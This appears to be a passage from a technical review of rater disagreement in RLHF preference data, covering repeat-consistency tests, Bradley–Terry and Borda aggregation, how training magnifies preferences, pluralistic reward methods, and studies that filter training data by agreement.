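Repeated judgments by the same rater distinguish the noisy panel from the divided one almost completely. A rater on the divided panel gives the same order each time, so the two rankings have a correlation of 1. On the noisy panel, two rankings by the same rater have an expected correlation of 0.09, no higher than between two different raters. Careful raters may also change their answers when outputs are nearly tied, but they should be consistent when the outputs differ more.

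How consistently people repeat their own choices also limits how much agreement a developer can expect. Suppose a rater has a steady preference but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If they judge the same pairs twice, their answers will match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Another rater with the same preference and error rate will agree with the first equally often, so 68% agreement would not be evidence that their tastes differ.

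The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* happened to repeat their own choices at this same rate. They were more consistent about responses they had first called much better (73.9%) than about those they had called slightly better (58.6%). Near-ties would produce a difference in this direction, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. Participants could also answer "About the same", so some of the failures to repeat may have been ties rather than reversals. The researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences.

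A good repeat test prevents people from answering from memory. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and saw some pairs again after a long delay with the responses in reverse order. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses as an attention check, and 46 of the 48 ratings of these pairs were the highest possible. Developers could use the same design for preferences, where reversing the order would also expose anyone who habitually favours the response on the left. Identical responses would then need "tie" as a permitted answer.

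Consistency within a single session is weaker evidence. Zhu and colleagues found no cycles in any individual designer's choices. People choosing at random among four images would produce cycles on 62.5% of prompts, so the result seems to rule out careless clicking. But the designers kept comparing images until their ranking was settled, and this procedure may have prevented contradictions or let the designers correct them.

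Changing the question can make a rater as inconsistent as waiting and asking again. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, two students per pair. The students compared the responses directly and, at another time, scored each response separately from 1 to 5. A student's scores implied the same answer as that student's direct comparison (one response, the other, or no preference) on 60% of pairs. Two students comparing the same pair directly agreed on 59%. After correction for chance, the students agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other (a kappa of 0.50 against 0.40), but the difference is small for people judging the same text.

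Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that students seldom disagreed strongly about the same items in both formats, and concluded that few items are inherently ambiguous. That is hard to establish with two raters, because even if an item splits the whole population evenly in both formats, two people will disagree about it in both only a quarter of the time. The overlap between the strongly disputed items was 0.25, roughly twice what we would expect if disagreement in the two formats were unrelated, so the items themselves probably contributed to the disagreement.

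*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looks for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored AI responses on a scale of about 100 points and sometimes saw the same exchange more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real preference to report, and another 32% as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one person was shown the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

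These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They report that greetings and other generic content always led to non-attitudes, but this is partly circular, since they used the content to categorize the cases.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. On pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because those people also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. According to the paper's abstract, this filtering shifted average ratings by more than 13 points. In the results section, however, 13.2 points is the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the panel, and dropping one half would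 move the overall average by only about half that.

The link between consistency and severity may also come partly from the scale. A rater who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent without distinguishing between them. The result shows that removing inconsistent raters can change whose views the aggregate represents, but it doesn't show that the remaining ratings are more accurate.

Repeat tests can't detect when raters understand the question differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will be consistent and look like members of opposed groups. A clearer question might remove their disagreement, but it wouldn't change a real difference in what they want.

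### Comparing raters across prompts

If a developer can't repeat any judgments, the next best evidence is how often each pair of raters agrees across many prompts. Two people may agree by luck on a single prompt, but luck evens out over many, while members of the same group will keep agreeing more than usual. This works even if each prompt has different outputs, because two people who like plain designs will tend to agree wherever one output is plainer.

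Zhu and colleagues already have data that could reveal opposed tastes. Any two designers on the appearance panel ranked images for the same 400 prompts, so chance would move their average tau by only about 0.025. The researchers used these averages to identify the two designers who stood out. A consistently negative average between designers would be evidence of opposed tastes, whereas an average near zero could come from noise or unrelated tastes. But five people are too few to show how common any taste is.

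Once the correlations suggest groups, a developer can analyse each one separately, as Legendre recommends. W is 0.09 for the whole divided panel but 1 within each group. But the developer has to form the groups on some prompts and calculate W on others, because sorting people by their answers creates agreement even in random data. Suppose a hundred people rank four outputs at random, and the developer splits them by whether they put A above D. The expected W is about 0.29 within each group and 0.01 for the whole panel. This agreement would disappear on new prompts, but agreement within real groups would remain.

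### Why raters of preference data disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement by reading disputed comparisons from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Each dataset has more than 10,000 pairs of responses, and several people judged every pair. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different responses, unless every rater's preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

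Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 diverging pairs from each collection, allowing more than one cause per pair. The commonest causes were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

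MultiPref also contained many disputes about whether and how a model should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes, and that style or unclear requests influenced more than 75% of them.

The researchers are probably right that simple noise isn't the whole explanation, but their method can't show how much of the disagreement noise accounts for. They inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters, and no rater judged a pair twice. Responses that differ in length can also provoke disagreement for reasons other than length. Leaving out slight preferences removed many near-ties before the analysis. The strongest evidence for real opposition is that on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had a rater who considered it significantly better. But one careless answer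 among three to five raters would be enough to produce such a split.

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, found many more outright mistakes, largely because they looked where mistakes were likely. They checked the labels in Anthropic's data against eight highly rated reward models. All eight disagreed with the human label on 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed with it on another 18.7%. Three people then re-judged 160 pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options, and explained their answers.

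The original label was plainly wrong in 64% of the pairs where all eight models and most of the new raters rejected it. In one, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original worker chose a response that suggested board games. These pairs come from 7.1% of the dataset, so such errors would account for less than 5% of all labels.

The causes were very different where the three new raters disagreed with each other. Only 2% of those cases involved a labelling error. In 37% the raters applied different thresholds, in 29% they used different criteria, and in 28% the choice was a matter of taste, such as whether a traveller should go shopping or visit a zoo. On the harmlessness data, the new raters often agreed that both responses were bad. Yeh and colleagues note that the original workers could not give that answer and had to pick a winner anyway.

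## What a reward model learns when raters disagree

Raters can disagree because of noise, because two outputs are nearly tied, or because groups of raters have opposed preferences. All three appear in a reward model's training data as conflicting comparisons. The model learns scores from these comparisons, and the gap between two outputs' scores depends on how evenly the raters split. Which output scores highest depends on the rule for pooling raters' judgments, which the developer may never have chosen deliberately.

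### Why the Bradley–Terry order is the rank-sum order

To fit the Bradley–Terry model, a computer looks for the scores under which each output's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this the retrodictive criterion. If each of $m$ raters compares every pair once and output $i$ wins $w_i$ times, the scores satisfy

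$$w_i=m\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(s_i-s_j).$$

Suppose A has a higher score than B. Then A has a better predicted chance than B of beating any other output, and a better than even chance of beating B. The right-hand side is therefore larger for A, so A won more often. By the same reasoning, equal scores require equal wins, so ranking outputs by score always gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

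The rank sums also give this order. A rater who puts an output in place $k$ out of $n$ prefers it to $n-k$ others, so an output with $w_i$ wins across $m$ raters has rank sum $R_i=mn-w_i$, and more wins mean a lower rank sum. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls it a familiar result that the Bradley-Terry model reproduces the won–lost order when every pair plays equally often.

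Since wins and rank sums differ only by a constant and a sign, they have the same spread, which is what W measures. If raters split fairly evenly, the logistic curve is close to a straight line, and W is roughly proportional to the variance of the scores:

$$W\approx\frac{3n^2}{4(n^2-1)}\,\mathrm{Var}(s).$$

The panel in the first section had a W of 0.36 and scores from 1.12 to −1.12. The hundred raters had a W of 0.09 and scores of 0.47, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.47. Both sets of scores give the order A, B, C, D. Lower agreement brings the scores closer together but doesn't by itself put them in the wrong order.

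The equivalence requires equal numbers of comparisons. If some outputs are compared mostly with weak ones, the Bradley–Terry model corrects for this and a count of wins doesn't, so the orders can differ. The scores are finite only if no group of outputs wins every comparison with the rest. When all the raters put A first, A's best-fitting score is infinite, and developers have to limit it, for instance with a penalty on large scores.

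### Preference learning as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies this result to RLHF. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they followed, or a lapse of attention. The paper proves that, whatever the reason raters disagree, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs orders outputs by their Borda count, which here is the average probability of beating another output.

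One alternative is to rank outputs by their average benefit to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by 1.2 units on average, even though 80% of them would vote against it.

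The two orders agree if the hidden context is ordinary noise, with errors that are independent and have the same distribution for every output. They can disagree if the hidden context includes membership in a group with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a choice between two outputs doesn't record how much the rater cares. They don't claim that average benefit is always the better rule, and they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

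### Three against two

The choice of pooling rule matters even in small panels. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that three raters rank three items ABC and two rank them BCA. Kendall's W is then 0.28.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Comparisons won, out of 10 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Majorities won, out of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry score | 0.31 | 0.62 | −0.93 |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the output that a majority prefers to each of the others. But B has the best rank sum, so the fitted model gives it the highest reward. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of the raters preferred B to A.

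There are reasons to favor either output. Three of the five raters prefer A to B, but the other two put A last, and nobody put B last. B leads only because the sample includes C, which is nobody's first choice. Without C, the reward model would give A the higher reward. The poor outputs in a sample can therefore determine which of the good ones gets the highest reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. If the three raters who want A falsely rank B last (ACB), the rank sums become 9 for A, 11 for B and 10 for C, and A comes first.

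*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small change that makes A win. The developer takes a majority vote on each pair, then trains on the winner alone. The paper proves that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of majorities they win. This rule always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one. It also treats a majority of three to two exactly like a majority of five to none, which is a drawback when the scores are later used to guide training.

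Franceschini and Maisano (2020), in *Aggregating multiple ordinal rankings in engineering design*, try to settle such disputes by checking which pooled ranking fits the individual ones best. They add the pooled ranking to the data as if it came from one more rater, and recalculate W. The higher the new W, the better the fit. In their example, ten designers ranked four concepts for a pocket projector by ease of use. Five designers put the stand-alone projector first and the other five put it last, and W was only 0.004. Four pooling rules gave four different winners:

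| Rule | Winner | W with the pooled ranking added |
|---|---|---|
| Most first places | Stand-alone | 0.018 |
| Most places in the top two | USB | 0.006 |
| Most places in the top three | Media player | 0.015 |
| Borda count | Embedded | 0.02 |

The Borda count fits best here, as Franceschini and Maisano report it often does. But the check inherently favours the Borda count, because among rankings without ties, the new W is highest when the pooled ranking follows the rank sums, for the same reason that the rank-sum order minimises squared disagreement. In the three-against-two case, adding BAC raises W from 0.28 to 0.36, while adding ABC raises it only to 0.33. If the developer counts pairwise choices instead, ABC matches 11 of the 15 and BAC matches 10. The check can therefore show that a pooled ranking fits badly, but it can't show which pooling rule is better.

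The projector example also shows that the order means little when W is this low. The four rank sums run from 24 to 26, so the Borda winner could change if one designer swapped two neighbouring concepts.

### From win rates to score gaps

If raters prefer A to B with probability $p$, the Bradley–Terry model fits that pair exactly by setting the gap between the two scores to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A win rate of 55% gives a gap of 0.20, and a win rate of 90% gives a gap of 2.20. With more than two outputs, the model smooths the gaps across pairs, as in the table above, but more disagreement still makes them smaller.

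Random mistakes shrink them further. If each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being the wrong way round, the observed win rate is

$$p'=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p .$$

With 20% of labels flipped, a true win rate of 70% becomes 62%, and the reward gap, measured in log-odds, falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A panel in which 40% of the answers are random clicks has the same flip rate, because half of the random clicks are right by chance. At any flip rate below one half, the ranking stays the same because every win rate moves towards 50% by the same proportion.

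In practice, raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) assumes that raters are right at least half the time, and more often when the true gap is larger. This kind of noise also preserves the order, because an output with a higher true score still has at least as good a chance against every opponent as a lower-scoring one, and so wins at least as many comparisons on average.

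Other patterns of mistakes can change the order:

- A shared bias, such as the one towards longer outputs, may make raters wrong more than half the time on certain pairs.
- The mistakes may run in one direction. If 60% of raters prefer A but three in ten of them click on B by mistake, and nobody makes the opposite mistake, A's win rate is 42%.
- The mistakes may be concentrated on one pair. Suppose A truly beats B 60% of the time and C 90% of the time, and B beats C 80% of the time. If A and C are both long and technical, raters who skim them might flip 45% of their labels on that pair alone. A still beats C, by 54 to 46, and still beats B. But its two win rates now add up to 1.14 and B's to 1.20, so B gets the highest reward.

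In the last case, no majority points the wrong way. The order changes because the Borda count adds up margins as well as victories.

### Single labels, soft labels and majority labels

Most comparisons have only one rater, who can't give a label of "55%". That turns out to matter less than it seems. When a rater drawn at random labels a pair, the label favours A with probability $p$, so the expected loss for a score gap $d$ is

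$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

The expected loss has slope $\sigma(d)-p$, so it is smallest when the predicted win rate $\sigma(d)$ equals the real win rate $p$. A soft label, which records the share of raters who preferred A, gives the same expected loss with less randomness. Single hard labels are therefore unbiased estimates of the win rate, and a reward model that sees enough of them should learn the right reward gap $d$.

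Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling, where a response typically appears in one comparison, with a public leaderboard of 130 language models, where each model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. Fitting one label on its own would push the gap between the two responses' scores to infinity. The reward model can learn a win rate of 55% only by treating many similar pairs alike, so that conflicting labels offset each other. If it memorises individual labels instead, it predicts near-certain preferences where raters would be almost evenly split.

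*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this problem. Three people looked at 150 pairs of responses and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. A widely downloaded reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one right answer, but at 0.57 when it had several. The researchers then had a language model judge each training pair ten times, and trained a reward model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores where the ten judgments agreed. The correlation rose to 0.63 on prompts with several right answers and stayed at 0.80 on the others. The improvement is modest for such a small test, which used three people's guesses about public opinion rather than a poll.

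Majority labels, by contrast, are biased estimates of the win rate. Panels of five turn a 55% win rate into 59%, and very large panels turn it into almost 100%. The table shows the score gap that a reward model would learn from unlimited data of each kind.

| True win rate | Single or soft labels | Single labels, 20% flipped | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 0.36 | 1.18 |
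| 70% | 0.85 | 0.49 | 1.64 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 4.75 |

As the panel grows, majority labels erase the difference between a narrow preference and a near-unanimous one. This mostly removes noise if the minority votes are mistakes, but if those raters want something else, it discards their votes before training starts.

Xiao and colleagues think single labels help explain why RLHF works so well despite the known faults of the Borda count. They prove that if every pair has exactly one label, so that each observed win rate is 0 or 1, the reward model gives the highest score to any output that wins all its comparisons. But the proof applies to the labels collected, not to the wider pool of people who might have supplied them. In the three-against-two example, a majority prefers A to each rival, yet if a different randomly chosen rater judges each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36%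 of the time. If one rater ranks all three outputs, as in InstructGPT, the theorem guarantees only that the reward model can reproduce that rater's order. Once a reward model learns from many similar prompts, the labels average out into win rates, and the model again ranks outputs by Borda count.

### How training magnifies a small preference

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order, since any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the same output with the highest score. This is true if the developer samples several outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, but not in the usual reinforcement-learning stage, where the size of the gaps between scores determines how often the model produces each output.

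The penalty for drifting away from the starting model is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output probabilities. Take two outputs that the starting model is equally likely to produce, with a score gap $d$. If $q$ is the new probability of the better-scoring one, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is where $d=\beta\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Putting in the log-odds for $d$ gives

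$$\frac{q}{1-q}=e^{d/\beta}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training raises the odds of the raters' preference to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, a model trained on a 55–45 preference produces the two outputs 55% and 45% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 10, so a 55–45 preference becomes about 88–12 and a 65–35 preference becomes 99.8–0.2.

The type of label matters here too. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a true preference of 55–45, flipping 20% of the labels changes the optimal policy's split from 88–12 to about 77–23, while using majority labels from panels of five changes it to about 98–2. DPO has the same optimum, so it magnifies preferences in the same way.

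The trained model's output also depends on the starting model. At the exact optimum, which real training may not reach, the trained model produces output $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of producing $y$. Suppose raters prefer one of two outputs 55–45, but the starting model was nine times as likely to produce the other. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the trained model would still produce the less popular output about 55% of the time.

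Whether the magnification is desirable depends on why raters disagree. It hardly matters if the two outputs are about equally good. If everyone shares a preference but makes many mistakes, the developer wants the magnification because it turns a weak signal into consistent behaviour. If 65 people want one output and 35 want the other, the 35 almost never get theirs, and training can't distinguish this case from the previous one.

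*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this narrowing of a model's behaviour and lists weaker optimisation as one remedy. Xiao and colleagues go further and propose that a model should reproduce a 60–40 preference by giving the two outputs 60% and 40% of the time. They say that RLHF does this whenever Bradley–Terry scores fit the preferences exactly. Their result applies when the reward model's scores are turned directly into probabilities, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1 and equal starting probabilities. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, 60–40 becomes about 98–2. But a $\beta$ of 1 would weaken the effect of every preference, including the ones that should be decisive. If raters reject a false answer by 90 to 10, the model would still give it 10% of the time.

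### One reward for opposed groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) that no single reward can represent groups with different preferences. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons learns the win rate for the whole population, which is an average of the groups' win rates weighted by their size. A language model trained on that reward therefore serves a group whose preferences differ from this average less well than a model trained for that group alone. The researchers prove a lower bound on this shortfall. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

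One experiment tested this with groups of raters simulated by GPT-4, and varied how many raters came from each group. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of the groups | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When one group of raters outnumbered the other two to one, the reward model did no better than chance for the smaller group, and with greater imbalance it did worse than chance.

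The theorem is weaker evidence against the average than the word "impossibility" suggests. It compares the shared model with a separate model for each group, and any shared model, including the one Chakraborty and colleagues propose instead, will fall short of that when groups want different things. The theorem doesn't show that the average is the wrong way to divide this shortfall among the groups.

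Their remedy first sorts raters into groups. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups settle. It then trains one language model, at each step using the reward for the group that the model currently serves worst. In one test, both groups preferred the resulting model to the untuned one, by GPT-4's judgment, in 57.5% and 60.0% of comparisons. Ordinary RLHF on data split ten to one scored 55.1% for the larger group and 45.1% for the smaller. The results come from 50 prompts, and GPT-4 also simulated the raters. Both groups can gain at once only because the comparison is with an untuned model, which leaves room for improvements that everyone likes.

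If two groups want opposite outputs equally strongly, the max-min rule gives each output half the time. It would do the same if one group had 99% of the raters, so a few careless raters who formed their own cluster would have as much influence as everyone else. The rule also has to compare the groups' rewards to find the worst-served group. Raters' comparisons determine scores only up to a constant, so adding ten to every score in one group's reward model would fit the data equally well and could change which group counts as worst off.

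*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) suggests a shortcut, claiming that the max-min solution always reduces to optimizing the reward of one least-favoured group. This can't be right when the groups' preferences are opposed. A model trained only on the second group's reward would nearly always give the output that group prefers and leave the first group with almost nothing, whereas giving each output half the time leaves the worse-off group with half.

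Some rules for combining groups' rewards fall between the average and the minimum. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treated countries in an international opinion survey as groups. They compared the average, minimum and maximum of the groups' rewards with an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. They report that the adaptive rule was consistently the fairest and kept competitive alignment scores. However, their fairness index measures how similar the groups' rewards are, so a model that served every country equally badly would get a perfect score.

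Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect the problem before choosing a rule. Their reward model gives each output a distribution of scores instead of a single number, and a wide distribution is a sign of hidden context. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, which mix judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. The outputs themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined.

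They then scored each response by the bottom end of its distribution, so a response had to be acceptable by both standards to score well. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The more cautious scoring reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method works well for finding pairs worth checking, but it can't distinguish the last section's noisy panel from its divided one, because it learns from pairwise choices that aren't linked to individual raters.

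### The case for a compromise

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every method of learning from preferences amounts to a rule for making collective decisions. Defenders of a single reward can accept this and reply that a single deployed model has to compromise anyway. Chakraborty and colleagues partly agree, since their stated goal is still one model for everyone.

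The choice of compromise greatly affects what each group of users gets. Suppose 65% of users want A, 35% want D, and the model can't tell the two groups apart.

| What the model gives | A's supporters satisfied | D's supporters satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| A 65% of the time, D 35% | 65% | 35% | 54.5% |
| A and D equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |

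Always giving A satisfies the most people, and each step towards equal treatment satisfies fewer. A developer can't choose between the rows from agreement statistics alone. They could reasonably choose the first row for formatting and reject it where the minority has much more at stake, as with the students who need a grant.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because one model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. According to the 2026 review of social choice, it can offer a range of answers side by side, write a statement that both groups accept, or match its answer to a preference the user has stated. Researchers can also give each user a personal reward built from a few components that all users share, so a handful of that user's choices is enough to estimate it. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes related methods that train several specialised models and merge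 them, or steer one model while it writes.

These methods all give the reward model context that was previously hidden from it. A reward model can't satisfy both people who want detail and people who want brevity if they type the same question. If one user adds "keep it short" to the prompt, the model can learn to score the brief answer higher for that user and the detailed answer higher for the other. Developers can use these methods only if the training data record what each rater wanted, or at least which comparisons came from the same person. When users give no hint of what they want, the model still needs a default answer.

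## Training experiments with low-agreement comparisons

In theory, a reward model can average out conflicting labels if it sees enough similar pairs, but with too little data it may memorise them instead. Since 2023, researchers have tested which effect matters more in practice by sorting comparisons by agreement, or a proxy for it, and training models on the different subsets.

### Kendall's W as a filter

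Devine tested W directly in May 2024 by using it to choose training data from the repeated GPT-4 rankings described in the first section. GPT-4 had ranked answers from seven language models five times for each of 2,714 prompts in 62 languages. Only the order of the answers and the order in which GPT-4 had to discuss them changed between runs, but the rankings still differed a good deal. Only 8.4% of the top answers came first in all five runs, and 20.2% of the bottom answers came last in all five.

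Devine calculated W for each prompt and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst answers to the most consistent 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then graded the trained models out of 10 on MT-Bench tasks in six languages. Devine also tested most of the models on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test that is scored without a judge.

| Training data | Prompts | MT-Bench | Belebele |
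|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 7.42 | 66.4% |
| Most consistent 25% | 674 | 7.84 | 66.9% |
| Most consistent 50% | 1,350 | 7.91 | 60.2% |
| Most consistent 75% | 2,018 | 7.78 | 66.2% |
| All | 2,714 | 7.71 | 53.5% |
| Random 50% | about 1,357 | 7.47 | – |

The comparison between the two halves is the best evidence for the filter because both contain the same amount of data. The consistent half scored 0.44 higher on average and did better in every language.

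The advantage over training on everything is only 0.20, and more than half of it comes from Russian, for which Devine left out the maths, coding and reasoning questions. The average gain in the other five languages is 0.12. Each row reports a single trained model, and the Belebele scores suggest that results vary a lot between training runs. As the filter gets stricter, the scores rise from 53.5% to 66.2%, fall to 60.2% and rise again to 66.9%, which is hard to explain by consistency alone.

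GPT-4 ranked the training data and a version of GPT-4 graded the results, so the trained models may partly have learned GPT-4's preferences, as Devine acknowledges. On Belebele, which doesn't have this problem, all three filtered models also beat the one trained on all the data.

Five runs of one model are a repeat test of a single rater, so a high W here means that GPT-4 ranked the answers similarly when their presentation order changed. It doesn't show whether other raters would agree with GPT-4, and data from one rater can't contain opposed groups.

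The filter probably selected prompts whose answers differed widely in quality. About 45% of the Vietnamese prompts were in the most consistent quarter, but only 13% of the French ones, perhaps because some of the seven models wrote poor Vietnamese. Devine gives a similar explanation, that the model has no contrast to learn from if the best and worst answers are nearly alike. If so, the filter helped by removing near-ties.

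### Human agreement as a filter

A year earlier, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) had sorted comparisons by how well people agreed and reached a different conclusion in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used an OpenAI dataset in which people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Some pairs had many raters, and the votes were 11 to 11 on one pair and 22 to 0 on another.

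Gooding and Mansoor made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set covering the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set. On 1,267 held-out comparisons, the model trained on the set covering the range of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the least accurate.

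They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
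| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that developers should include a range of agreement levels instead of maximizing agreement. The table only partly supports this. Training on the range gave the best results for coherence and relevance, but much worse results for factual consistency than training on the high-agreement set. Averaged over the four qualities, the random sample scored highest at 0.63, and the range and high-agreement sets tied at 0.57. The held-out comparisons were also a random sample, which favoured training sets with a similar mix of easy and hard pairs.

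The researchers then used each reward model to train a small summarisation model. The reward model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement again gave the best results, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement comparisons gave the worst. However, they measured this with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and they acknowledge that automated metrics often miss the finer points of quality.

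The lowest-agreement set's poor result is unsurprising. When raters split 11 to 11, there is no majority to learn, and whichever label the developer uses is arbitrary. The result shows that a reward model learns little from 2,000 such pairs alone, but it doesn't show that they do harm when mixed with thousands of clearer ones.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because Devine changed the amount of data along with its consistency, while Gooding and Mansoor kept the amount fixed. Some conflict remains even when the amount is the same. Devine's consistent half did better than a random half, but Gooding and Mansoor's high-agreement set did no better than a random sample.

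One possible reason is that the filters differed in strictness. Devine's consistent half contains every prompt with an above-average W, so agreement still varies within it, while the high-agreement set contains only the clearest cases. A reward model trained on such cases may learn to recognise bad summaries but not to choose between two decent ones.

The training methods also differ in the data they need. Devine's method directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, so it matters most that this answer is better than the rejected one. A reward model has to score many similar outputs during reinforcement learning, so its training data needs to include some comparisons between answers of similar quality.

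### Labels that reward models reject

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they can't be filtered by rater agreement. In *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, Wang and colleagues used a substitute they call preference strength. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, shuffling the data differently each time, and averaged the ten score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, which means that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even after training on that label.

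The researchers checked the preference-strength measure against GPT-4's judgments of the validation data. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

They then divided the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each.

- The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than chance on the validation data.
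- The next two produced models that were right about half the time.
- The other six produced useful models, but the highest tenth wasn't the best of them. The model fitted those pairs very quickly and seems to have learned superficial patterns, much as the high-agreement summaries may have taught superficial ones.

Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths made them roughly as useful as normal data.

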